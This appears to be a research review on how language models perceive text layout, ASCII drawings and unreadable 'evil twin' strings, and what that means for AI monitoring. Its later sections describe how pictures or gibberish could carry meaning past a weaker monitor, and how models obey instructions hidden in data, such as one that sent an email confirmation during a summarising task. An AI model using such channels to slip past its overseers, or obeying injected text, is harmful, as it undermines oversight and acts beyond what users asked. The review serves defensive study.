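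The researchers then put @@ into the aluminum passage, where it has no such meaning, and kept the lines the same length. The heads divided their attention between the line break and @@, and the model no longer reliably predicted the break. For comparison, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break remained the most likely next token. A few pairs, mainly ones that occur in code or as separators, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

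The effect also appeared when the model was asked directly which of two lines is shorter. The model tended to judge the length of a line containing @@ by the part after the marker. Making that part longer than the other line switched the model's answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, though they call the parallel only suggestive. In both cases, a cue that is usually informative causes an error when it appears in the wrong setting. Human overseers would have trouble anticipating such errors in a monitor, because two stray @ signs don't change how long a line looks to a person.

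### Other layouts and other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for the row and the column of a table, and others that register how much room was left on a line that ended early. The amount of room is useful because the first word of the next line must have been too long to fit. These features can all look like vague "line break" features, and Gurnee and colleagues understood them only after testing them on text built for the purpose.

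Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same arrangement in a different task and an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences that had a set number of words and ended in a given word. Three attention heads in one layer responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached. Much like the boundary heads in Claude, these heads compare a curve of positions with a curve of target lengths.

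The text doesn't have to state the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and the beginning of a third. They replaced the model's activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from a text whose strings were shorter. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, so it must store the length at the closing mark and use it later. They also searched a large collection of ordinary text for places where the heads were active, and found the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, and table cells padded with spaces to equal width. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples show the range of uses but not how common each one is.

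T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-breaking study on several families of open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the table shows how often the top prediction was a line break where one belonged, the share of the variation in position that a probe explained, and the share of the variation in the average vectors that lay in three directions.

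| Model | Correct line breaks | Explained by probe | Best layer | In three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 6 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 36% | 6 | 78.8% |

Size explains little of this, since the largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the line breaks right and the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from how much formatted text each family was trained on, but didn't test this. The position signal also peaked in later layers than it did in Claude, and never in the first two layers. A tool built to read the count from one model would therefore have to be rebuilt for another.

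Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether the curve matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Erasing the three directions that contain it sharply increased the model's errors, while erasing three random ones had little effect. They then trained a small set of extra weights solely to bring the model's internal vectors closer to an ideal spring shape. This training never rewarded a correct line break, but it reduced the average distance between the predicted and correct breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

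In a further experiment, Todd and colleagues copied only the improved curve back into the original model, and the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The training must have made other helpful changes outside the part of the model that the researchers had targeted. The curve is therefore part of the mechanism, but it leaves much of the model's skill at the task unexplained.

Models represent other kinds of layout less uniformly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used probes on three small open models to identify the column of a table with at least 98% accuracy, the indentation of Python code with about 94%, and the row of a table with only 75% to 82%. The representation of columns formed a simple curve, whereas that of indentation took up two or three dimensions. Attention heads rearranged the indentation values far more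 in Qwen3-4B than in the two Gemma models, though probes did equally well on all three.

Probes can give misleading results, as they did for the depth of nested brackets. Bassi and Tomar report nearly perfect accuracy on the examples that the probe learned from, but only 53% to 57% on new ones (chance would be about 9%). The probe had probably learned which bracket characters tend to appear at which depth. Erasing the relevant directions made all the probes much less accurate, but Bassi and Tomar didn't check whether it changed what the models wrote. Their evidence that these models use the information is therefore weaker than the evidence for line breaks.

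### How such structure forms

These curves appear without anyone designing them, because they help a model predict text, and in at least one case they appear rather suddenly. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model to predict line breaks in artificial text of fixed width. Early in training, erasing the directions that would later hold the character count had no effect. The curve formed at about the time the model began to predict breaks accurately, and the same erasure did more and more harm as the curve approached its final shape.

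*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models represent months, years and places as curves. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so March appears with May as often as June appears with August. The researchers prove that this regularity forces the months into a circle in a simplified kind of word model, and they find matching shapes in large language models. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

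No one has extended that explanation to positions in a line, although the two cases are closely similar. If it applies there too, layout perception would be hard to keep out of a model by filtering its training data, because the structure would depend on many weak regularities instead of a few obvious examples.

### Pictures in characters and in code

Line breaks involve only position. Tarng and colleagues tested whether models also represent what a drawing depicts. They removed all comments and labels from their drawings, so that no word in the code named the subject, and then looked at which features became active. Besides the "eye" feature, which responds to eyes in prose, in SVG code and in faces made of characters, they found many others, including features for mouths, ears, noses, legs, and whole dogs and cats. They found these features in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the more capable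 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The eye feature needs only the top two lines of the head as context in the character face, or a single circle in the SVG face. Its response also varies with the number of characters in each line, the colours of the circles and the overall dimensions of the drawing. A person would use the same kinds of clue, but would get them by looking at the finished picture.

The order of the text matters for a language model in a way that it doesn't for a person, because the model processes tokens in sequence and its activity at one token can reflect only the text up to that point. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the eye feature stopped responding to them. But this test also changes the picture. The eyes of the character face end up above the head, and a filled SVG circle covers any shapes that come before it in the code. A hand-drawn dog is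 a cleaner case, because reordering its shapes doesn't change how it looks on a screen as long as they don't overlap. Its nose came before its eyes in the code, and no nose feature responded. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, the feature appeared.

The features also respond to the wrong shapes. In another drawing of a dog, a "mouth and lips" feature responded most strongly to the curves of the jowls. After the researchers moved all the mouth-like curves away from the eyes in the code, it responded most strongly to the dog's collar (a red rounded rectangle) and even to the bell. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. The mistake is reasonable, since a red rounded rectangle near a pair of eyes could well be a mouth in another drawing.

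### Turning a smile into a frown

To find out whether features also influence what a model draws, Tarng and colleagues used *steering*. This means adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the model's internal vector x while it writes:

x′ = x + α · d

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses or reverses it. The researchers gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant) the code for a yellow smiley and asked for a drawing in a similar style. Without steering, it produced another smiley, with the mouth slightly lower. When the researchers steered negatively on a "say smile" feature, it produced a frown. At about half that strength, the mouth was a straight line. Steering the same feature also turned the smile in a character face into a frown.

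The "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and "say wrinkles" gave it wrinkles, while the drawing kept its original bold colours and round shapes. The researchers had found these features by looking for activity on plain sentences about smiles, cats and so on. Features identified from prose therefore changed the coordinates in a drawing, which is better evidence of a shared concept than activity alone.

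Features that make the model more likely to write a certain word worked better for steering than features that respond when the word or its picture appears in the input. The model may therefore use partly different features to recognise a smile and to draw one.

The study is preliminary. Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and they present individual drawings without saying how often the effects occur. Their examples are mostly concrete things such as faces and animals, so it is unclear whether the models have similar features for artistic style or mood. They also didn't trace how the features become active. For line breaks, researchers can follow the computation from token lengths to the final prediction, but no one has published a comparable account of how a model comes to represent an at sign as an eye.

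Tarng and colleagues also leave open whether a model pictures a drawing before starting it. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) partly answer this for eight open models trained only on text and code. The models wrote short programs that drew on a 24-by-24 grid. When the prompt specified every shape, position and size, 98% of attempts were accurate enough to pass. When it gave only a subject and the model had to compose the picture, quality differed widely between models. Given the 98% pass rate, the ability to write drawing code doesn't explain this difference.

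The researchers then used probes to look for a plan. Before a model had written any code, its activity contained a rough layout, but no more than the prompt already implied. While the model was drawing, its activity tracked the picture so far. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that these models build a picture step by step rather than following a complete plan from the start. Larger commercial models may work differently.

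### Reading a picture from the inside

For an overseer, the most useful result is that the eye feature responds to drawings even after the researchers removed every label. A monitor that reads only the words in such a file has no evidence of what the drawing shows, but the activity of the model processing it contains something close to the word "eye". An overseer with access to that activity could look for mismatches, such as strong "face" features in a passage that never mentions a face. None of these studies built or tested such a monitor, so they don't show how many pictures it would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

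Mouth features activated on the dog's collar, which suggests that a monitor that used these features would have a problem with false alarms. The features would presumably activate on buttons too, and files full of circles and rounded rectangles are common in web development. The order effects suggest that the monitor would also miss things. If a nose feature activates only after the eyes have appeared, whether the monitor detects the nose depends on the order of the shapes in the file.

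The overseer would also need to know what each feature represents. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of position features often sound plausible but miss what the features do. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the counting mechanism with probes alone, but made little progress because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

An overseer can read features in the agent itself or in a separate monitor. Features in the monitor show how the monitor represents the text, which may differ from how the agent represents it. Features in the agent are more direct evidence, but an active "face" feature doesn't show that the face affects what the agent does next. For line breaks and smiles, researchers established such effects by changing the model's internal activity and observing its output. An overseer would have to do the same for each suspicious case.

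A model that fails to name a drawing may still have detected some of the drawing's parts, so its answers alone could understate what it detects.

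## How well models recognise pictures and layout in text

Researchers can also ask a model what a text picture shows. The broadest comparison of models on this task is ASCIIEval, which Jia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It contains 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts such as animals, buildings, sports and logos. The drawings average 17 lines and about 640 characters. Annotators deleted any words inside the drawings and removed drawings that were ambiguous or unrecognisable.

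For each drawing, the model receives the characters and four possible answers, and must reply with the letter of the right one. The wrong answers come from the same group of concepts, so for a drawing of a dog they might be three other animals. Guessing would score 25%. Three people who each tried 100 of the drawings got 100, 98 and 97 right, an average of 98.33%.

Jia and colleagues tested more than 50 models released between 2023 and 2025. They also showed the models that accept images the drawings as images, and then the text and image versions together. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, with the date of each model.

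| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 55.90 | 87.81 | 86.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 50.65 | 83.07 | 81.64 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 43.40 | 82.62 | 75.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.94 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 31.29 | 40.41 | 36.68 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 28.28 | – | – |

From text alone, GPT-5 led DeepSeek-V3, the best open model, by 19.96 points. All these scores include lucky guesses. If a model picks at random whenever it doesn't recognise a drawing, a score of s per cent means it recognised a fraction (s − 25)/75 of the drawings. By that estimate, GPT-5 recognised about 41% of them, DeepSeek-V3 15% and Claude Opus 4 8%. The estimate is rough because a model that recognises only part of a drawing, such as an ear, can still rule out some wrong answers, such as a fish.

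GPT-5 identified 87.81% of the drawings when given them as images, which contain no information that the characters don't. It can evidently recognise most of these things by their shape, but has trouble recovering the shape from the sequence of characters.

GPT-4o's accuracy was seven points lower with text and image together than with the image alone, and the largest loss for any model was 12.23 points. Jia and colleagues write that every model lost accuracy this way, but in their full results five open models gained, each by less than three points. The text did contain something useful, since models sometimes got a drawing right from the text and wrong from the image, but they couldn't combine the two.

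Reading the characters may interfere with recognising the picture they form. The open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 34.83% on images at its normal resolution, but 52.32% when Jia and colleagues shrank the images until the individual characters blurred. Open models that were better at reading ordinary text in images tended to be worse at this task. The researchers suspect that developers have trained recent models to read letters at the expense of noticing what the letters form.

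### Small drawings and large ones

Models did best on small drawings when given text input, but with images they did better on larger drawings, up to about 800 characters. Jia and colleagues attribute the first result to small drawings packing their features into a few neighbouring characters. In a small drawing, a dog's face may be a short string that the model has seen many times, much like an emoticon, while in a large drawing the same face is spread over a dozen lines.

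*When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained models to turn the rows of a grid into columns. The text model GLM-4-9B got 92.7% of 12-by-12 grids entirely right, but only 0.8% of 20-by-20 grids. Glyph, a related model that received images of the same grids, still got 90.8% at the larger size. To test whether Glyph was simply the better model, the researchers also gave it images in which the entries ran on as continuous text. It then did worse than the text model, so its advantage came from the visible columns, at least on this task.

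These models are small, and larger ones will handle larger grids. But a model that has to reconstruct columns by counting makes more mistakes when there is more to count, so a score on small drawings is probably a poor predictor of how well the model can read a diagram that fills a screen.

### A second collection, with different scores

*ASCIIBench*, from December 2025, has 5,135 drawings in 752 classes, and its questions also have four answer choices. GPT-4o scored 80.26% when given the drawings as text, nearly twice its score on ASCIIEval. GPT-5-mini scored 61.97%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.23% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 32.01%.

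GPT-4o scored about the same on both collections when given images, with 82.16% on ASCIIBench and 82.62% on ASCIIEval. Whatever made ASCIIBench easier for it affected almost only the text version, so easier drawings or wrong answers don't seem to explain the difference. Stray words could be part of the reason, since the two groups cleaned their drawings differently, though GPT-4o can read words in images too. Neither study explains the difference, and I wouldn't put much weight on either text score as a measure of what GPT-4o can see in text.

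It is also odd that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, beat GPT-5-mini by 15 points on text. *ASCIIBench* limited answers to 50 tokens, which leaves almost no room to go through a drawing line by line. This may have hurt GPT-5-mini more because it is designed to reason before it answers. In both collections, adding the text to the image helped little or not at all. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 84.13% with the image alone to 73.84% with both.

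### Tables, graphics code and a shared skill

Models that do well on ASCIIEval also tend to do well with other text in which position matters. Jia and colleagues compared models' ASCIIEval scores with their scores on two existing tests, TableEval, which consists of questions about tables, and SGP-Bench, which consists of questions about pictures that the model receives only as graphics code. The correlation was 0.78 with TableEval and 0.85 with SGP-Bench, where 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

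Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared underlying skill. That is plausible, since all three tests require the model to work out from a sequence how things are arranged. But the correlations could also reflect overall ability, because a model with more and better training will usually score higher on almost any pair of tests. Graphics code also has the higher correlation of the two even though it requires no counting of characters, which fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a shared skill. If the tests do share a skill, it may be assembling parts into a whole, with column-counting as a separate difficulty.

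Training is a better test, because practice at one task should then improve another. Huang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (April 2026). They wrote descriptions of up to eight objects ("A is above B", "C is to the lower left of A") and made a matching character grid for each description. Models were much better at describing a grid than at drawing one. GPT-4.1 got 72.5% of the relations right when describing and 53.6% when drawing, and Qwen3-30B got 55.8% and 29.2%.

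Bad drawings led to more wrong answers. Qwen3-30B correctly answered 75.0% of questions about the arrangement from the description alone, 66.6% when it had to draw the grid first, and 83.7% when it was given a correct grid with the description.

Huang and colleagues next trained copies of Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples, either to draw grids from descriptions or to describe grids. They tested the copies on questions in plain words, without any grids. Three of the four tests came from other researchers.

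| Test | Before training | After learning to draw | After learning to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own questions | 75.0% | 82.2% | 73.7% |
| StepGame (directions) | 54.9% | 64.8% | 48.8% |
| bAbI task 19 (finding routes) | 17.8% | 34.8% | 28.5% |
| SpartQA (complex descriptions) | 26.5% | 69.8% | 70.7% |

Learning to draw helped on every test, which is fairly good evidence that laying out a grid and reasoning about space in words have something in common. The huge gain on SpartQA is less informative than its size suggests, because learning to describe grids produced the same gain. The cause must be something both kinds of training provide, perhaps just practice with spatial vocabulary.

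Drawing also did not make the model better at reading layouts. Its accuracy on questions about a grid with no description fell from 83.2% to 78.6%. The experiment therefore supports a link between drawing and spatial reasoning more than the link Jia and colleagues propose between recognising pictures, reading tables and understanding graphics code.

The difference between reading and drawing matters to an overseer. The models in this study would have been better at recognising a layout in a document they were given than at producing an accurate one for another reader.

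Drawing errors persist in newer models that write graphics code. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (August 2026) tested models on mathematical diagrams in TikZ, a drawing language common in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code that ran 89.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code ran only 70.7% of the time, but it produced the most precise diagrams when it did run. GPT-5.4 often miscalculated coordinates in code that ran without an error message, so checking only that the code ran would not have revealed these mistakes.

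### Text pictures as a test for bots

Models do worst on pictures of letters. *Perceptual Gaps*, from April 2026, examined whether websites could use text pictures as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to let people in and keep bots out. Each puzzle was a random string of 7 to 15 letters and digits, drawn with text characters in one of more than 50 lettering styles. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received the puzzles as text and solved none of them.

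Models did hardly better with images. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the only success, one in 628 attempts, according to the project's web page, *captcha llm demo*.

A score of zero partly reflects the marking, because one wrong character fails the whole string. A model that reads each character correctly 60% of the time will get an 11-character string entirely right about once in 275 tries. At 90% per character, it will succeed nearly a third of the time. The study also measured how similar each answer was to the true string. From text, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 39.38%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19.17% and GPT-5.2 12.50%, so Gemini at least was recognising a fair number of characters.

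Random strings also prevent a model from guessing the whole from a part, because the first half of a string gives no clue to the second. In an ordinary picture, a model that recognises whiskers can guess the rest of the cat.

It is unclear whether more thinking time would help much. Most of the models answered within a few seconds, but DeepSeek v3.2-exp took 84 seconds on average and reached a similarity of only 12.78%. In a single trial with its highest thinking setting, Gemini 3 Pro spent over 145 seconds on a simple puzzle and got one character right. Written reasoning didn't help Qwen3-8B on ASCIIEval either, although it helped enormously in the keystroke puzzles of Hou and colleagues. A model can follow keystrokes by applying known rules one at a time, but it may not know what to look for in a drawing until it has some idea of the whole.

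*Perceptual Gaps* doesn't measure how well people do on its puzzles and only observes that they look easy to people. It also predicts that models would learn to solve the puzzles if websites adopted them and somebody trained models to do it. Jia and colleagues found something similar with images of drawings, where training on about 12,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 34.83% to 75.83%. Training helped less with text. Qwen3-8B didn't improve when trained on questions and answers alone. Training it on GPT-5's explanations raised its score from 28.28% to 35.66%, but the researchers suspect that the model had mostly memorised fragments of drawings.

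### Newer models

The most recent model on the ASCIIEval leaderboard is GPT-5, from August 2025. Commercial models improved quickly before then. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.49% from text, and its successor scored 50.65%. The best models of late 2026 are very likely better than GPT-5, but the later scores are for related tasks, so they don't measure the difference.

The closest test is a personal benchmark from about March 2026, FretBench's *i asked 14 ai models to read guitar tabs*. Guitar tabs are six lines of characters, one for each string, with numbers showing where the player's fingers go. GPT-5.4 scored 70% with the guitar's standard tuning. With one string tuned lower, it scored 72% and the Qwen models scored 88%. The task requires a model to follow positions along the lines, but not to recognise a shape.

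Image understanding has improved too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, from about June 2026, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems. Claude Opus 4's score of 40.41% on images of text drawings is therefore probably a poor guide to Anthropic's current models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3% on a test with specialised professional charts, also shown as images.

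In September 2026, Benson observed in *FontBench* that leading models can turn a screenshot into a working web page but still make visual mistakes that are obvious to a person.

### Features without recognition

Tarng and colleagues found features for eyes, ears, and whole dogs and cats in several Claude models. This finding is compatible with Claude Opus 4's result on ASCIIEval, where it was barely better than chance at naming drawings.

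An eye feature shows that the model has detected an eye, but ASCIIEval requires the model to choose between four animals, all of which may have eyes. Detecting an eye is therefore not enough to identify the animal. The model would need to recognise the proportions of the body or the shape of the tail, which depend on characters many lines apart.

The drawings also vary more in ASCIIEval than in most research on features. Researchers who study features tend to begin with a few clean examples, such as a round face with two @ signs for eyes, while ASCIIEval includes drawings of the same subject in many styles, some outlined and some shaded. A feature that works well in graphics code may also be much less reliable in character art, where tokens obscure how the characters line up.

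The model then has to put what it detected into the required form, such as one letter, an exact string, or at most 50 tokens. The form of the output can affect performance even when the task stays the same. Nedungadi and colleagues had eight open models draw the same subjects in SVG and in a set of drawing commands invented for the study. All eight did better in SVG, by an average of 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 5, probably because they had seen a lot of SVG in training.

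No one has yet measured both a model's internal features and its answers on the same large set of drawings. Such a study could show how often a model detects the right parts but names the wrong animal. Until then, a low score doesn't establish that a picture has no effect on a model.

### When agent, monitor and person see different things

An agent may recognise a picture that its monitor misses. Suppose the agent is GPT-5 and the developer uses Qwen3-8B as the monitor to save money. After the rough correction for guessing, the agent recognises about 41% of the ASCIIEval drawings and the monitor about 4%. Even if the agent recognises every drawing that the monitor does, about 37% of the drawings are recognisable to the agent but not to the monitor.

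GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 25 points apart, so even a large monitor may still be vulnerable to this. Two models with the same score could also fail on different drawings, so a developer would have to test the particular monitor with the model it oversees.

Recognising drawings is harder for a monitor in real use than for a model taking the ASCIIEval test. In ASCIIEval, models are told that there is a drawing and given four options that include the right answer. A monitor reading an agent's files isn't told that a drawing is there and has no options to choose from. Jia and colleagues note that safety training centred on ordinary wording has already failed on pictorial text.

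A person may also see at a glance a picture that both the agent and the monitor miss. People identified over 98% of the ASCIIEval drawings, and the CAPTCHA puzzles are designed for people to read. Such a picture is less likely to influence what the agent does, but the agent can still pass it on. For example, an agent that assembles a public web page from other people's text might include an obscene drawing that visitors recognise immediately, even though a monitor approved each line.

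People can therefore help find what monitors miss, even if they can inspect only a small sample of transcripts. They need to see the text as its readers would, because a log viewer that wraps long lines can distort the drawing.

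## Strings that people cannot read but models can

Some strings look to a person like a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code, but a model responds to them much as it would to an ordinary sentence. The reverse happens with text pictures that people easily recognise but models miss.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found such strings for many everyday prompts (requests to a model). They call the strings "evil twins", because a model treats them like the original prompt although people can't make sense of them. An automated search produced each twin. To measure how closely it matched, the researchers used relative entropy, as Cachin did for hidden messages, but applied it to the model's answers:

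d = average of [ log P(answer | original prompt) − log P(answer | twin) ]

The average is taken over the model's answers to the original prompt, and a lower d means a closer match. For a request to describe how stars form, the twin scored 4.4. GPT-4 had tried to guess the prompt from 100 of the answers, and its guess, a sensible English question about what leads to new stars, scored 16.3. The gibberish twin's closer match is less surprising because the search optimized each twin for d, which also depends on the style and length of answers.

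The twins also worked on other models. The researchers took 100 twins found with the open model Vicuna-7B, gave them to 14 models, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Vicuna-7B got the top grade for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62, and Claude 3 Haiku, the only model below half, for 36.

### Questions about unreadable text

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can use the information in such strings. They started with 100 easy arithmetic problems and 100 short statements about invented people and companies, so that no model could know the answers about them from training. Another automated search turned each text into a string from which two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could recover the original. Seven models then answered plain English questions about the strings. For comparison, the models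 also answered from the original text and from a version with its words shuffled and exclamation marks inserted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: string | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
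| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The search did not use the last five models. On average, they answered 80% of the factual questions and 54% of the arithmetic questions correctly from the strings, compared with 98% and 88% from the original text. The two models used in the search averaged only 31% on arithmetic from the strings. The strings therefore don't just exploit a quirk of one model's vocabulary. Llama-3-70B also understood far more of the strings than Gemma-2-9B did, so an agent may understand strings that its monitor does not, as with text pictures.

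Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, turning the instructions into unreadable strings but leaving the answers readable. These models won between 47% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on readable instructions. Much of their performance probably came from the answers. On a broader test, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with readable instructions, 54.7% with strings, and 51.6% with no instructions. The strings made a clearer difference for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with strings and 63.1% with no instructions, compared with 76.0% with readable instructions.

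### Keywords, context or learned associations

A simple explanation is that models pick out the informative words and ignore the rest. The strings that Duan and colleagues found keep many words of the original, and deleting those words generally changed a model's internal activity more than deleting the other words. When the researchers barred the search from using the original words, the results were much worse.

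Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took ten-token strings that made the open model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation, and edited them one token at a time. In 73% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were keywords that only a few related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers, which could be replaced by almost any token but not deleted. The last token had the most effect on the continuation. Ordinary prompts behaved similarly, and the researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in them.

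But keywords alone aren't enough, because GPT-4o solved only 25% of the arithmetic problems from shuffled texts containing every word of the original, against 53% from the strings. Either the order of the words or the added fragments must help, and the comparison doesn't show which. Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential 70% of the original tokens, in their original order. Four models then solved 12% to 25% of the problems, compared with 41% to 75% from the strings. This comparison favors the strings, though. In the paper's example, a problem about starfish arms, the shortened text omits one of the three numbers needed for the answer, while the string contains all three.

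Studies of evil twins have reached different conclusions about how many tokens matter. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown token, which usually disrupted the twins more than it did ordinary prompts. They concluded that the twins depend on nearly all their tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted tokens instead and found that a single token, often a punctuation mark at the end, had far more influence than the rest. The unknown-token marker may itself have disrupted the models' processing in the earlier test.

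Models also seem to use context to work out the missing structure. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a string became more like its activity on the original text as the model read the question that followed, especially at words connected with the topic. The same string might therefore have a different effect in front of a different question. Grammar can help too. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when invented words are arranged in ordinary grammatical patterns, models process them partly with the same neurons as real English.

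The third possibility is that models have learned associations that people lack. Melamed and colleagues (2023) cite a made-up phrase that led the image generator DALL-E 2 to draw birds. Raphaël Millière suggested that its parts resembled the Latin names of two bird families, which few people would notice. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) proposes that the way tokenisers split text lets language models understand some kinds of gibberish, but calls this "pure speculation". Evil twins contain more tokens that are rare in training data than ordinary prompts do. This is consistent with unusual associations, but Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that rare tokens may be easier for the search to exploit because models have learned little about them.

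Keywords and context together probably explain most of the success on factual questions, where the answer is often a word in the string. Associations could explain more of the success on arithmetic, but no experiment here isolates their effect.

People may also be able to read more of these strings than this section's title suggests. Duan and colleagues compared models only with other models. A patient person given the starfish string and the question might well find the three numbers and guess the rest. When Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at each string next to the continuation it produced, they could often tell which tokens were important. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 possible replacements, compared with a median of 15 for the others.

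### The same sentence as material or as a command

A language model can treat the same sentence as information or as an instruction, much as a program can be read in a textbook or run on a computer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a school newsletter that contains the sentence "Please reply in French." A good summary would mention that the school wants replies in French, but a model that takes the sentence as a command would write the summary in French. A person reading the newsletter understands every word, but the words alone don't determine how the model will treat the sentence.

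*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error by a model acting as an email program. Its task was to summarise emails without following any requests in them. One email about a team-building event, which was not written to trick the model, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

To measure how well models keep the two roles apart, Zverev and colleagues place a sentence x either with the task s or in the data d and compare the model's answers:

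separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here g(task, data) is the probability distribution of the model's answers, and D measures the difference between two distributions. A model that joined the task and the data into one text would score zero, because the text would be the same whether x had been in the task or the data.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers built a test of 9,160 examples in which x is a question with a distinctive answer. In one, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and x asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The practical score is then:

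separation = (answered with the task, but not in the data) / (answered with the task)

GPT-4 answered 83.3% of the questions when they came with the task. Its separation score was 20.8%, meaning that it also answered about four fifths of those questions when they were only part of the text. Separation scores for the nine models ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, and larger models did not do better. Gemma-2B's high score partly reflects its weakness at answering questions, since it answered only 36.7% of them even when they came with the task.

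The test is somewhat harsh because it puts the data where a user would normally type, and chatbots learn to do what users ask. Clearer prompts raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped write the test. The seven open models' average score rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Further training raised their score to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the questions they should have answered, down from 67.8%.

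### Marking the role inside the model

Developers usually label the role of each part of a model's input by putting special tokens around it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes on identical passages with different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. In a conversation about gardening, the probes classified the model's written reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the labels were present and 83% when they were all removed. The model evidently infers who is speaking from a text's style as well as its label, and when the two conflicted, style usually had more influence. The more strongly models confused roles in this way, the more often they obeyed text that they should only have read.

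A model that detects a conflict between instructions may still resolve it incorrectly. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found early signs inside a model that it had detected a conflict between the developer's and the user's instructions, but the model did not consistently follow the developer's.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark the role in the vector of every token. If a token belongs to an instruction, its vector stays as it is. If it belongs to the data, the model rotates the vector by 90 degrees, which amounts to swapping neighbouring numbers and changing a sign:

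(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

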